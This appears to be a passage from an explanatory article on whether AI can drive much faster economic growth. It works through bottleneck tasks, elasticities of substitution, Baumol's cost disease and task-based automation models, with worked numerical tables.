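# AI, economic bottlenecks and growth: does faster growth depend on machines replacing human labour?

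## Bottlenecks, substitution and growth: the basic concepts

In the economics of growth, a bottleneck task is an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output, no matter how productive the other tasks become. Forecasts of very fast growth from artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on whether people will still have such tasks to do. For example, a workshop might make chairs in three steps: cutting the wood, assembling the parts and finishing the surface by hand. If each step takes an hour per chair, three workers with eight-hour days, one at each step, make eight chairs a day.

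Now suppose machines do the cutting and the assembly instantly and for free. If the finisher carries on alone, the workshop still makes eight chairs a day. If the other two workers take up finishing as well, it makes 24. More or better cutting machines won't raise output any further. The workshop can grow beyond that only with more finishers, a faster way of finishing, or a machine that does the finishing too.

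The example assumes that extra cutting cannot make up for an unfinished surface and that no machine can do the finishing. Real economies are less rigid on both counts, and economists have a separate measure for each.

### Capital, labour and why accumulation runs down

Labour is hours of work. Capital is the stock of durable things that people have made to produce more, such as machines, buildings, software and the computers that run AI. A production function, written Y = F(K, L), gives the output Y that an economy produces from any amounts of capital K and labour L. Economists usually assume that doubling both machines and workers doubles output. If only the number of machines doubles, output less than doubles because there are fewer workers per machine, an effect called diminishing returns to capital.

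Investment is the part of output that goes into new capital, and depreciation is the capital lost to wear and obsolescence. Suppose output per worker equals the square root of capital per worker, people invest 20 percent of output, and 10 percent of capital depreciates each year. With one unit of capital per worker, output is 1, investment is 0.2 and depreciation is 0.1, so capital grows by 10 percent a year. At four units, output is 2 and investment and depreciation are both 0.4, so growth stops. If people then invest 30 percent of output, capital rises to nine units and output to 3, and growth stops again.

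Robert Solow worked out the general form of this process in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). (His version has a growing workforce to equip instead of wear and tear, but the logic is the same.) For production in fixed proportions, like the chairs, he wrote that "the first bottleneck to be reached limits the rate of output". He also described an economy that is so productive and saves so much that capital and income per head rise without limit. Many forecasts of AI-driven growth assume something like that case. They rely on a capital feedback loop, in which people invest part of output in machines, the machines produce more output, and people invest part of that again.

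So far the loop has not driven growth by itself. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2016) put United States output per person, adjusted for inflation, at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a steady rise of about 2 percent a year. He also broke down the growth of output per hour in private business from 1948 to 2013, which averaged 2.5 percent a year. A rising ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1 percentage points, and changes in the workforce, including more schooling, contributed 0.3. The remaining 2.0 points were total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Jones measured TFP as if each hour of labour had become more effective, and included the effect of the extra capital that higher productivity generates. Because TFP is a residual, it does not show why labour became more effective,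 and past automation may be a large part of the reason.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a review of the theory, explains why long-run growth had to come from technology that makes labour more effective. If capital and labour are poor substitutes, adding capital pushes output per person towards a ceiling set by what an hour of labour can do. Better machines have the same effect as more machines, so the ceiling keeps rising only if an hour of labour can do steadily more.

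The 2 percent growth rate is not fixed. By Jones's figures, living standards in Western Europe and the United States took from the year 1 to 1820 to double. More recently, American labour productivity growth has slowed, from 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6 percent since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025).

### Two elasticities

The capital-labour elasticity, ε, measures how readily an economy replaces labour with capital when their relative price changes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour for each one percent change in their relative price. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, employers end up with about 5 percent more machines per worker when ε is 0.5, and about 20 percent more when ε is 2.

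Economists call capital and labour gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, ε, is below one, and gross substitutes when it is above one. The distinction matters when the number of machines grows but the number of workers does not. The table assumes 100 workers and gives capital (K) and labour (L) equal weight in the standard formula for output, Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε. At ε = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(KL).

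| Machines | Output, ε = 0.5 | Output, ε = 1 | Output, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| Without limit | approaches 200 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In the first column, labour is a full bottleneck, so output cannot exceed 200 however many machines are added. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, output has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in machines raises it only about threefold, so growth from accumulating machines alone still fades away. When the elasticity is above one, output becomes nearly proportional to the number of machines, and reinvestment can sustain growth without more workers if people save enough.

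The capital share and the labour share are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. An ε of one is also the threshold above which an input's share of income rises as the input becomes more abundant. If machines per worker double and ε is 0.5, the relative price of a machine's services falls by three quarters, so the income of owners relative to workers halves. If ε is 2, the price falls by only about 30 percent and owners' relative income rises by about 40 percent. The same arithmetic applies to goods. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which is a poor substitute for other things and took a larger share of people's spending when it was scarce. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, noted that computers' share of American output also fell as they became more abundant, from about 3 percent to 2 percent over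 25 years, because prices dropped faster than quantities rose.

The task elasticity, σ, is a separate number that measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose a firm produces reports from 100 units of research and 100 units of checking, weighted equally, and then loses half its checking. To restore its old output, it must raise research to about 167 units if σ is 2, or to 200 if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no amount of research is enough. In the chair workshop, σ is zero because every chair needs all three steps.

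The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, ε, can differ from the elasticity between tasks, σ, so quoting one as evidence about the other, as people often do, can mislead badly. For example, a robot could completely replace the worker who finishes a chair while the chair still needed every step. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this distinction into a model where output requires many tasks and either labour or capital does each one, whichever is cheaper. Tasks are complements, with σ below one, but when machines become cheap enough relative to wages, firms use them for more tasks. This raises the automation share, β, which is the fraction of tasks that capital does. Once β can adjust in this way, ε no longer equals σ. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output.

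### Baumol's cost disease

A bottleneck can slow a whole economy even while most of its industries are improving quickly. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides activities into two kinds by the role labour plays in them. In manufacturing, labour is a means of making the product, and the buyer of an air conditioner does not care how many hours went into it. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour from its five players combined, and audiences would object to an attempt to reduce it.

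In a numerical example of his model, an economy has 100 workers, who either make appliances or teach. At first, each worker produces one unit of appliances or lessons. Productivity in the appliance factories then grows 2 percent a year, while productivity in teaching stays the same. People keep wanting one unit of lessons for each appliance.

| Year | Appliances per factory worker | Factory workers | Teachers | Output of each | Price of a lesson, in appliances | Growth per year |
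|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 35 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 2 | 0.67% |
| 69 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 104 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 8 | 0.22% |

Factory wages rise with factory productivity, and schools have to match them or lose their teachers. A lesson therefore costs 2 percent more each year, although the lesson itself has not changed. Lessons take half of all spending at the start and 89 percent after a century. Baumol's formula for the economy's growth rate after t years is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the fast sector and K is the ratio of teachers to factory workers at the start. The economy's growth rate falls towards zero over time, even though factory productivity keeps growing at rate r.

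Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending and so hold back overall growth. The word "disease" is a little misleading for the economy in the table, where growth slows but people still end up with nearly twice as much of both goods as they began with.

The result depends on people consuming the two goods in fixed proportion. Baumol also considered the case where they divide their spending between the goods in fixed proportion, which means an elasticity of substitution of one. Workers then don't move between sectors, lessons shrink towards zero as a share of the quantity consumed, and growth stays at 1 percent. He expected education to absorb more and more income because families would keep paying for it, whereas grand houses full of servants had already almost disappeared.

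The line between the two kinds of activity can also shift. Baumol thought that an activity's technology largely determined which kind it was, and that nothing could replace a physician's personal attention. But he conceded that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with far higher productivity. Much of the present disagreement is about whether AI will do the same for teaching and medicine. The cost disease argument cannot settle this, because the list of slow sectors is one of its assumptions.

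### Levels and growth rates

When the chair workshop went from 8 chairs a day to 24, its output grew very quickly during the change and then stopped growing. A one-time rise in output like this is called a level effect. Free software would also have a level effect. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of an essay by Jones, points out that software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it free would raise output without causing endless growth.

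While a level effect is under way, it is easy to mistake for a permanent rise in the growth rate. Suppose AI raises output by 20 percent, spread over ten years, in an economy that would otherwise grow at 2 percent. Growth runs at about 3.9 percent for the decade and then returns to 2 percent. Now suppose a second economy's growth rate rises from 2 to 3 percent permanently. After ten years it is only 10 percent above the 2 percent path, so data from that decade would wrongly suggest that the first economy had the larger long-run gain. The second economy overtakes the first in the nineteenth year, and after fifty years it is 63 percent above the 2 percent path, while the first is still 20 percent above it.

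Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting from levels for a related reason: people have poor intuitions about growth rates. Growth of about 4.7 percent a year sounds modest, but it doubles an economy's income in 15 years, while growth of 2 percent raises it by only 35 percent. At 16.6 percent, income grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires about 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten.

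### Which accelerations need the bottleneck gone

Trammell and Korinek distinguish between a permanently higher growth rate, a growth rate that rises without end, and the mathematical extreme in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. The last is physically impossible, but they treat it as a path an economy might resemble for a while, until land or energy ran short. "Explosive growth" here means growth whose rate keeps rising, though some authors use the phrase for sustained growth of about 30 percent a year.

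A level effect can occur while a bottleneck remains, as when the workshop tripled its output with finishing still done by hand. A long run of level effects, as machines take over one task after another, can also produce a temporary speed-up, holding growth above its old rate for decades. A permanently higher rate requires faster improvement in the tasks that limit output, whether because the people doing them become more productive or because machines take them over. If finishers got 4 percent faster every year, the workshop could grow at 4 percent a year for as long as that lasted.

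For growth to keep accelerating while people still perform an essential task, their productivity at that task must rise at an ever-increasing rate. Otherwise, machines must take over the task, or people must find a way to do without it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. How long that takes depends on how readily machines can replace people in the remaining tasks, and on how fast people improve at the tasks they keep.

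## Theory: when accumulating machines can drive growth by itself

The simplest test of the capital feedback loop treats the economy as two inputs, machines and labour. It gives an exact condition under which the loop can keep an economy growing by itself, but because it leaves out individual tasks, it cannot show which task is the bottleneck.

Output in the model is

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

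A is the productivity of a machine and B the productivity of a worker, so AK and BL measure how much K machines and L workers can do. The weight a, between zero and one, sets how much machines matter in production. The exponent ρ is another way to express the capital-labour elasticity, ε. ρ is negative when ε is below one, zero when ε equals one and positive when ε is above one. It reaches one when machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

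### Output per machine

Now hold A, B and L constant and let K grow without limit. Dividing output by the number of machines gives

Y/K = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)(BL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The labour available to each machine, BL/K, shrinks towards zero, and the effect on output depends on ε.

When ε is below one, ρ is negative, so the machine term a(AK)^ρ approaches zero as K grows. Output approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·BL, which does not depend on K or A. This limit is the ceiling of 200 in the earlier table.

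When ε equals one, the formula becomes Y = (AK)^a·(BL)^(1−a). Output has no ceiling, but output per machine falls towards zero.

When ε is above one, the labour term shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate, and output per machine falls towards A·a^(1/ρ) but never below it. With equal weights, A = 1 and ε = 2, this limit is 0.25. In the earlier table, output per machine was 0.43 with 1,000 machines and 0.30 with 10,000. However many machines people have already built, the next one still adds more than 0.25 units of output.

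### The growth condition

Machines also wear out, so a positive minimum is not enough. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·Y/K − δ. Growth slows as machines accumulate, because Y/K falls. For ε above one, it slows towards s·A·a^(1/ρ) − δ. Without any technical progress, then, growth continues at a positive rate only if

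s·A·a^(1/ρ) > δ.

If the left side is smaller than δ, growth eventually stops.

Solow worked out the case of ε = 2 in his 1956 paper. John Pitchford extended the result to other constant elasticities in *Growth and the Elasticity of Factor Substitution* (1960). Olivier de La Grandville's *In Quest of the Slutsky Diamond* (1989) compared economies that start from the same position and differ only in elasticity. It showed that lasting growth requires an elasticity above a threshold.

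To see how demanding the condition is, take an economy with roughly realistic proportions. Capital earns a third of income, the capital stock is worth three years of output, people invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. In units where output is 1 and K is 3, this means a = 1/3, A = 1/3 and BL = 1. Capital initially grows by 1.7 percent a year.

Suppose machines suddenly become perfect substitutes for workers, but no more productive than before. Each additional machine then adds as much output as the latest one does today. If the capital stock is three times annual output and its owners receive a third of that output, each machine adds one ninth of a unit a year. Investing a fifth of this adds new machines equal to 2.2 percent of the stock each year, while 5 percent wear out. The economy can maintain its machines only because workers also produce output,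 and growth eventually stops. Output settles 20 percent higher, which is a level effect.

| ε | Minimum output per unit of capital | Total rise in output before growth stops | Rise in machine productivity above which growth lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 12.5% | no rise is enough |
| 1 | 0 | 15.5% | no rise is enough |
| 1.5 | 0.012 | 16.8% | 20.25 times |
| 2 | 0.037 | 17.5% | 6.75 times |
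| 5 | 0.084 | 18.9% | 2.96 times |
| Perfect substitution | 0.111 | 20.0% | 2.25 times |

The third column hardly changes from top to bottom. With today's machines, easier substitution does little more than raise the level at which growth stops. The last column changes greatly, because a high ε makes better machines far more valuable. In this model, high substitution is necessary but not sufficient for growth from accumulation alone. Under perfect substitution, more saving could replace better machines, but people would have to invest over 45 percent of output. At ε = 2, they would have to invest more than 100 percent.

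Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, writes the condition for a fully automated economy in a simpler form, g = s·q − δ, where g is the growth rate, s is the share of output invested, q is the yearly output of one unit of machine capital, and δ is the depreciation rate. Simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh produce annual growth of 18 percent after full automation. Latham-Proença traces this figure to a q of 0.5, depreciation of 10 percent, and households choosing to invest 56 percent of output because returns are so high. If they invested 20 percent instead, the same machines would produce no growth. Latham-Proença reports having no credible estimate of q for a capital stock that includes robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines.

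Much cheaper machines give much faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, modelled an economy with ordinary capital and digital workers that can do everything a human worker does, but no technical progress. Output depends on the number of workers, human or digital, with an exponent of 0.7 and on other capital with an exponent of 0.3, and investment adds to both. They found that the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. They estimated the actual cost by taking an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and dividing it by the number of operations per second that a dollar of computing hardware could perform. This gave about $15,000 per worker, so investing 20 percent of output would be just enough to reach 30 percent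 growth.

A machine like that is far outside the table's range. If it does work that would otherwise cost $60,000 a year, each dollar spent on it at first yields $4 a year, 36 times the return under perfect substitution with today's machines. The $15,000 covers only computing, not a body for physical work, and assumes software as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed depreciation far below 30 percent a year. If all capital lost 20 percent a year, as chips with a five-year life do, a digital worker would have to cost about half as much to give the same growth.

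So for economies where machines can do all the work, the theory allows anything from a 20 percent level effect to growth of 30 percent a year. The outcome depends on how much output a dollar of machines produces, which can't be inferred from an estimate of ε.

### Machines that keep improving

All of these calculations hold technology constant. Trammell and Korinek then ask what happens if machine productivity, A, keeps rising. Under perfect substitution, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A grows, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the next.

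In the worked example, with perfect substitution and machines already 4.5 times as productive as today's, investing 20 percent of output sustains growth of 5 percent a year. If A then rises by 2 percent a year, growth reaches about 15 percent after 35 years, 35 percent after 70 and 75 percent after 105. This is explosive growth in the strict sense, although the machines improve at a steady, ordinary pace.

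The same thing happens at any ε above one, because A multiplies the minimum output per machine. So an economy that fails the growth condition today will eventually meet it if its machines keep improving. At 2 percent a year, the 2.25-fold rise takes 41 years and the 6.75-fold rise takes 96. When ε is below one, improving the machines never has this effect, because the ceiling depends only on labour. Trammell and Korinek judge that ε is at or below one in present economies.

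Past growth came from making labour more effective. Trammell and Korinek argue that machine productivity could rise in future because inventors work on whatever is holding output back. While labour is scarce, the profitable inventions are those that get more out of an hour of work. Once machines can substitute for people, labour no longer limits output, and improving the machines becomes more profitable. This argument explains the incentive to improve machines, but the inventions still have to be possible.

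Trammell and Korinek show that although people might save less as they grow richer, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration if their willingness to postpone consumption stays within fixed bounds, because the return on investment keeps rising. The acceleration could stop if people lose interest in further consumption quickly enough as they grow richer. Owners of capital currently save more than wage earners, so a shift of income towards them would raise investment, unless the owners are mostly retired people running down their wealth.

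### When rising wages pay for robots

The transition to high substitution need not begin with a breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that can already build a robot able to do everything a worker does, at a cost of 1/θ units of output. At first nobody builds any, because people are cheaper. As equipment accumulates and technology improves, wages rise while the robot's price stays the same. If α is capital's exponent in production, robots become worth building once

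K/L > (1/θ)·α/(1 − α).

With α equal to one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. On those figures, a complete robot worker would already pay for itself at any price below roughly $850,000, assuming it works human hours and lasts as long as other equipment. At $1.7 million, it would pay for itself only after capital per worker had grown by 2 percent a year for 35 years.

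From then on, machines and people are perfect substitutes at the margin, even though the robot's design and price have not changed. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually if machines that can do all work can be built at a finite cost, however high.

However, profitable robots do not immediately bring fast growth. With the saving, depreciation and capital share of the worked example, a unit of capital adds one ninth of a unit of output when robots first become profitable, which is too little for accumulation alone to sustain growth. General productivity must first rise by a further factor of 2.25. That takes about 60 years at 1.3 percent a year, the rate that goes with 2 percent growth in income per person.

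The argument also depends on the price of robots staying constant relative to output. If people had to install, repair and supervise robots without getting faster at it, the price of a working robot would rise along with wages, much as the price of a lesson does in Baumol's model. A model with one kind of labour cannot be used to determine whether robots could take over that work too, because it does not distinguish between tasks.

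### Machines that only build machines

Accumulating machines may drive growth without replacing people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines build machines without human help, but producing consumer goods still requires labour. If each machine used to build machines makes A new ones a year, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of machines used this way and δ is the share that wears out each year. A shortage of workers doesn't slow the growth of this stock.

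The effect on living standards depends on the elasticity in the consumer sector. If it is one, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. With α equal to one third and a machine stock growing by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and workers continue to receive two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. If the elasticity is 0.5 and capital starts with a one-third share, consumption can never rise by more than half without better labour productivity, however many machines the other sector produces.

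Fast growth and a stable labour share can coexist in this case, but only if the elasticity is exactly one, so Trammell and Korinek set the case aside. They note that it somewhat resembles recent decades, when manufacturing became more capital-intensive while consumer services kept employing people. They also mention that unpublished work by one of them has found little sign of such a growth explosion starting in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

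### Land

An input that nobody can produce, such as land, changes the outcome even if machines replace people completely. Trammell and Korinek write output as

Y = A·F(K, L)^0.95·W^0.05,

where W is a fixed amount of land that earns 5 percent of income, F combines machines and labour, and A is now the productivity of all inputs together. Once machines have made human labour negligible, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent. Some of that becomes extra capital, and in the long run capital also rises by 1 percent, which adds another 0.95 percent to output. The next round adds 0.95 × 0.95 percent, and so on. The total is 20 percent, so

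g = g_A/(1 − 0.95) = 20·g_A,

where g_A is the growth rate of A.

When labour earns two thirds of income and capital one third, the same series adds up to only 1.5 percent. Full automation therefore makes long-run growth more than ten times as fast for the same rate of technical progress. The growth rate is constant, though, so this is not explosive growth in the strict sense. If technology stops improving, growth gradually slows to a stop.

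The economy may also take a very long time to reach its long-run growth rate. Suppose capital earns 95 percent of income from the first day, A rises by 1 percent a year, and saving, depreciation and the initial capital-output ratio are as in the worked example. Growth starts at 2.6 percent a year and reaches about 6 percent after 50 years and 9.5 percent after a century, while the long-run rate is 20 percent. If people invest 56 percent of output instead, growth starts at 14 percent. Saving therefore has a large effect over any period a forecaster cares about, even though the formula for long-run growth doesn't include it.

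*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objected that models of endless accumulation rest on a knife-edge, because growth continues for ever if the exponent on capital is exactly one but dies away if it is even slightly smaller. That is correct if technology does not change, and land is the obvious reason why the exponent might be smaller. But if technology keeps improving, growth does not die away when the exponent falls from 1 to 0.95. Long-run growth is still 20 times the rate of technical progress, which is enough to transform living standards within decades once the economy is near that rate.

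### Could natural resources stop growth sooner?

The land formula assumes that the owners of natural resources always receive 5 percent of income. If resources are instead gross complements to everything else, their share rises as machines multiply, and they replace labour as the bottleneck. Moll and Imas show that an ordinary textbook model with automation can easily produce a growth explosion, but they note that such models implicitly assume, among other things, that no physical inputs are scarce.

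Trammell and Korinek reply that the limit is far away. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, and the share is not rising appreciably. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can mine and refine them.

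If energy use rose in line with output, it would take about 430 years to grow by the factor of 5,000 that sunlight allows at 2 percent growth a year, 47 years at 20 percent, and 32 years at 30 percent. Sunlight therefore does not rule out several decades of very fast growth, but such growth could not be permanent without large gains in efficiency.

The low income share of natural resources is weaker evidence, because it reflects how scarce they are now, while the effect of a sudden expansion depends on how well other inputs can replace them. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that objections about fixed inputs rarely come with numbers. As an example, suppose resources earn 5 percent of income, their supply is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is 0.5. Then no amount of machinery can raise output more than 20-fold. With an elasticity of 0.2, the limit is just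 over twofold.

Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often well below one over short periods and rise considerably over longer ones. They infer from this that resources' share of income has stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use resources better. If so, output in a fully automated economy eventually depends on the pace of such inventions. They still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first if machines take over research as well as production, because resources initially earn so little of total income.

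The more immediate difficulty is how quickly people can expand supply. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment in the current build-out of AI, with demand for computing already pushing up electricity prices. People can produce more of all three, so these shortages do not limit output permanently. But they raise the cost of a working machine and delay the next round of investment, and both effects can slow a feedback loop that depends on rapid reinvestment.

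### Who would buy the output?

Demand cannot be weak in the two-factor model, because people either consume output or invest it, and firms sell whatever they produce. The Foundation for American Innovation doubted this in 2023, arguing that if owners spent all their income on more capital, the economy would produce far more than anyone consumed and profits would collapse. It also gave the usual Keynesian reply that such shortfalls in demand are temporary and that governments and central banks can correct them by raising spending.

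In a newer argument, weak demand becomes a lasting problem because it discourages innovation. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that very large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, and that the shrinking consumer market may then offer too little return on developing better AI. The BIS report set out a version of the model four months earlier, in June. The model has two kinds of households, workers and owners of capital, and owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. Firms can automate more and more tasks, but they pay for the next innovation only if they expect enough profit from it.

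Automation moves income from workers to owners, who put much of it into further AI investment. Firms expect a smaller market for the next innovation's output, so fewer of them fund that innovation, and automation stalls before machines take over all tasks. In the simulation, growth first rises above its historical 2 percent a year and later falls below it. Under other settings, the same model produces accelerating growth. BIS says the difference depends on how much of AI profits comes from consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how soon AI products become obsolete, all of which are uncertain today.

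A market can grow even while its share of output shrinks. If investment rises from 20 to 56 percent of output, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, consumption falls from 80 to 44 percent. But if output then grows by 18 percent a year instead of 2, after about four years consumption is higher than it would otherwise have been. A declining share would stop innovation in a growing economy only if the cost of innovating grew roughly as fast as the economy, or if firms gave up before the growth arrived. Many AI firms also sell to other firms, including those that build machines, and those sales can grow even while consumers' share of spending falls.

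A falling labour share does not always mean poorer workers, either. With equal weights, 100 workers and ε = 2, increasing the number of machines from 100 to 10,000 cuts labour's share of income from 50 to 9 percent but raises the wage 5.5-fold. Trammell and Korinek compare the robots to immigrants whose skills differ from those of the existing population, and whose arrival leaves existing workers better off as a group.

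This reply is weakest when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, which is also when the feedback loop is strongest, because adding machines then does not raise wages at all. Wages can even fall if better robots draw capital away from the equipment that people work with. In Trammell and Korinek's example, with a capital exponent of one third, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity. Land makes matters worse, because under perfect substitution the growing stock of machines competes with workers for a fixed amount of it, and if only the machines improve, wages fall towards zero.

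Owners would then have to do most of the consuming, or governments would have to redistribute some of the owners' income. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* concludes from a series of models that output is unlikely to shrink, because the conditions required are too extreme. It still finds that reduced spending by displaced workers could push AI-driven growth towards the low end of current forecasts, and identifies policies that would counteract this.

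Interest rates may eventually help distinguish between the outcomes. In the BIS simulations, the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps, rises if AI drives accelerating growth. If demand becomes the bottleneck, the rate also rises at first but then falls below its starting level. Higher interest rates in the early years of automation would therefore be consistent with either outcome.

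## Theory: how tasks that still need people limit output

Economists can study what happens when machines take over some work and people keep the rest by dividing production into tasks. Machines can replace people completely within a task, even if the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

### From Zeira's model to weak links

Most of this work starts from Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), restate his model in a simple form. Producing anything takes a list of tasks. Labour does each task until someone automates it, and after that capital can do it. The task elasticity, σ, is exactly one, so the tasks combine into

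Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where α is the weight of the tasks that machines do. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when α is one third and 3 percent when α is two thirds.

In this model, automation raises both the growth rate and the capital share. But automation continued throughout the twentieth century, while American growth and the capital share stayed roughly stable for most of that period.

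In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model an economy in which researchers can automate old tasks or invent new ones for people to do. If both happen at the same pace, the fraction of tasks that are automated stays constant, and so do the growth rate and capital's share of income.

Aghion and colleagues instead keep the list of tasks fixed and set σ below one, which makes every task essential. Jones and Tonetti do the same, and point out that new tasks are hard to add to such a model because one more essential task could easily lower output. They treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Keeping the list fixed makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out the possibility that people keep finding new kinds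 of work.

### What automation does to workers and machines

Suppose machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest, with capital and labour spread evenly over their own tasks. Output is

Y = A·[β·(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where ρ now stands for (σ − 1)/σ. K/β measures the capital on each automated task, and L/(1 − β) the labour on each remaining one. An increase in β therefore spreads the machines more thinly and concentrates the workers.

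The table assumes 100 workers, 100 equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, with A chosen so that output starts at 100.

| Machines | Automated tasks | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 111 | 10 | 2,762 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 101 | 100 | 5,050 | 99% |

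In an economy with 100 tasks, half of them done by people, increasing the number of machines from 100 to 10,000 barely doubles output. If those 10,000 machines then take over 40 more tasks, output rises 14-fold because each of the 10 remaining tasks has five times as many workers. Each automated task has fewer machines than before, but this hardly matters because machines were plentiful.

In the aggregate, automation of this kind looks as if it had made labour more effective and capital less effective. Aghion and colleagues found this surprising because one might expect better use of machines to show up as more effective capital. The result helps explain why measured progress has taken the form of more productive labour, even though so many inventions were machines.

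Automating another task raises output only if each automated task has more machines than each remaining task has workers. With 10,000 machines and 99 automated tasks, these two numbers are almost equal, so automating the last task would not raise output until people build more machines.

As long as people still do some tasks, output has a limit even with unlimited machines, but that limit rises sharply as people do fewer tasks. It is 200 when they do 50 tasks, 5,000 when they do ten and 500,000 when they do one.

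### Why ε is larger than σ

Suppose wages rise relative to the price of machines. If the division of tasks between workers and machines is fixed, firms can only adjust how much of each task they use, and σ measures how far they do so. Firms that can also reassign tasks will give more of them to machines. This raises the ratio of capital to labour further, so ε is larger than σ.

The table shows an extreme case because its machines are equally good at every task. When firms divide the tasks in the best way, output is half the number of machines plus half the number of workers. Machines and workers are then perfect substitutes and ε is infinite, although σ is still 0.5.

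An estimate of ε is therefore an upper bound on σ. Jones and Tonetti use this to justify a σ of 0.3, towards the low end of the estimates of ε that they cite. An economy with bottlenecks can still have a high ε, because firms may have plenty of tasks left that machines can do. Once those run out, ε falls to σ.

Jones and Tonetti also show that automating a task does not raise productivity at the moment of the switch, if firms switch as soon as the costs are equal. The gain comes later, because the work has moved to something that improves faster than people do. Say a worker does a job for $30 and a machine does it for $40. Once wages have risen enough that the worker also costs $40, the firm switches and at first saves nothing. If the machine's cost then falls by 5 percent a year while wages rise by 2 percent, after ten years the machine does the job for $24 and a worker would charge $49.

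### What infinitely productive machines would add

Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Put those tasks in group 1 and all others in group 0, so that

Y^ρ = a·Y₁^ρ + b·Y₀^ρ,

where a and b are the weights of the two groups. Under competition, the share of costs that goes to group 1 is s = a·Y₁^ρ/Y^ρ, which means that b·Y₀^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ. Because σ is below one, ρ is negative, and Y₁^ρ falls to zero as Y₁ becomes infinite. Only the other group's term is left, so new output satisfies Y_new^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ, and

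Y_new/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of costs made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One third (half of all labour) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

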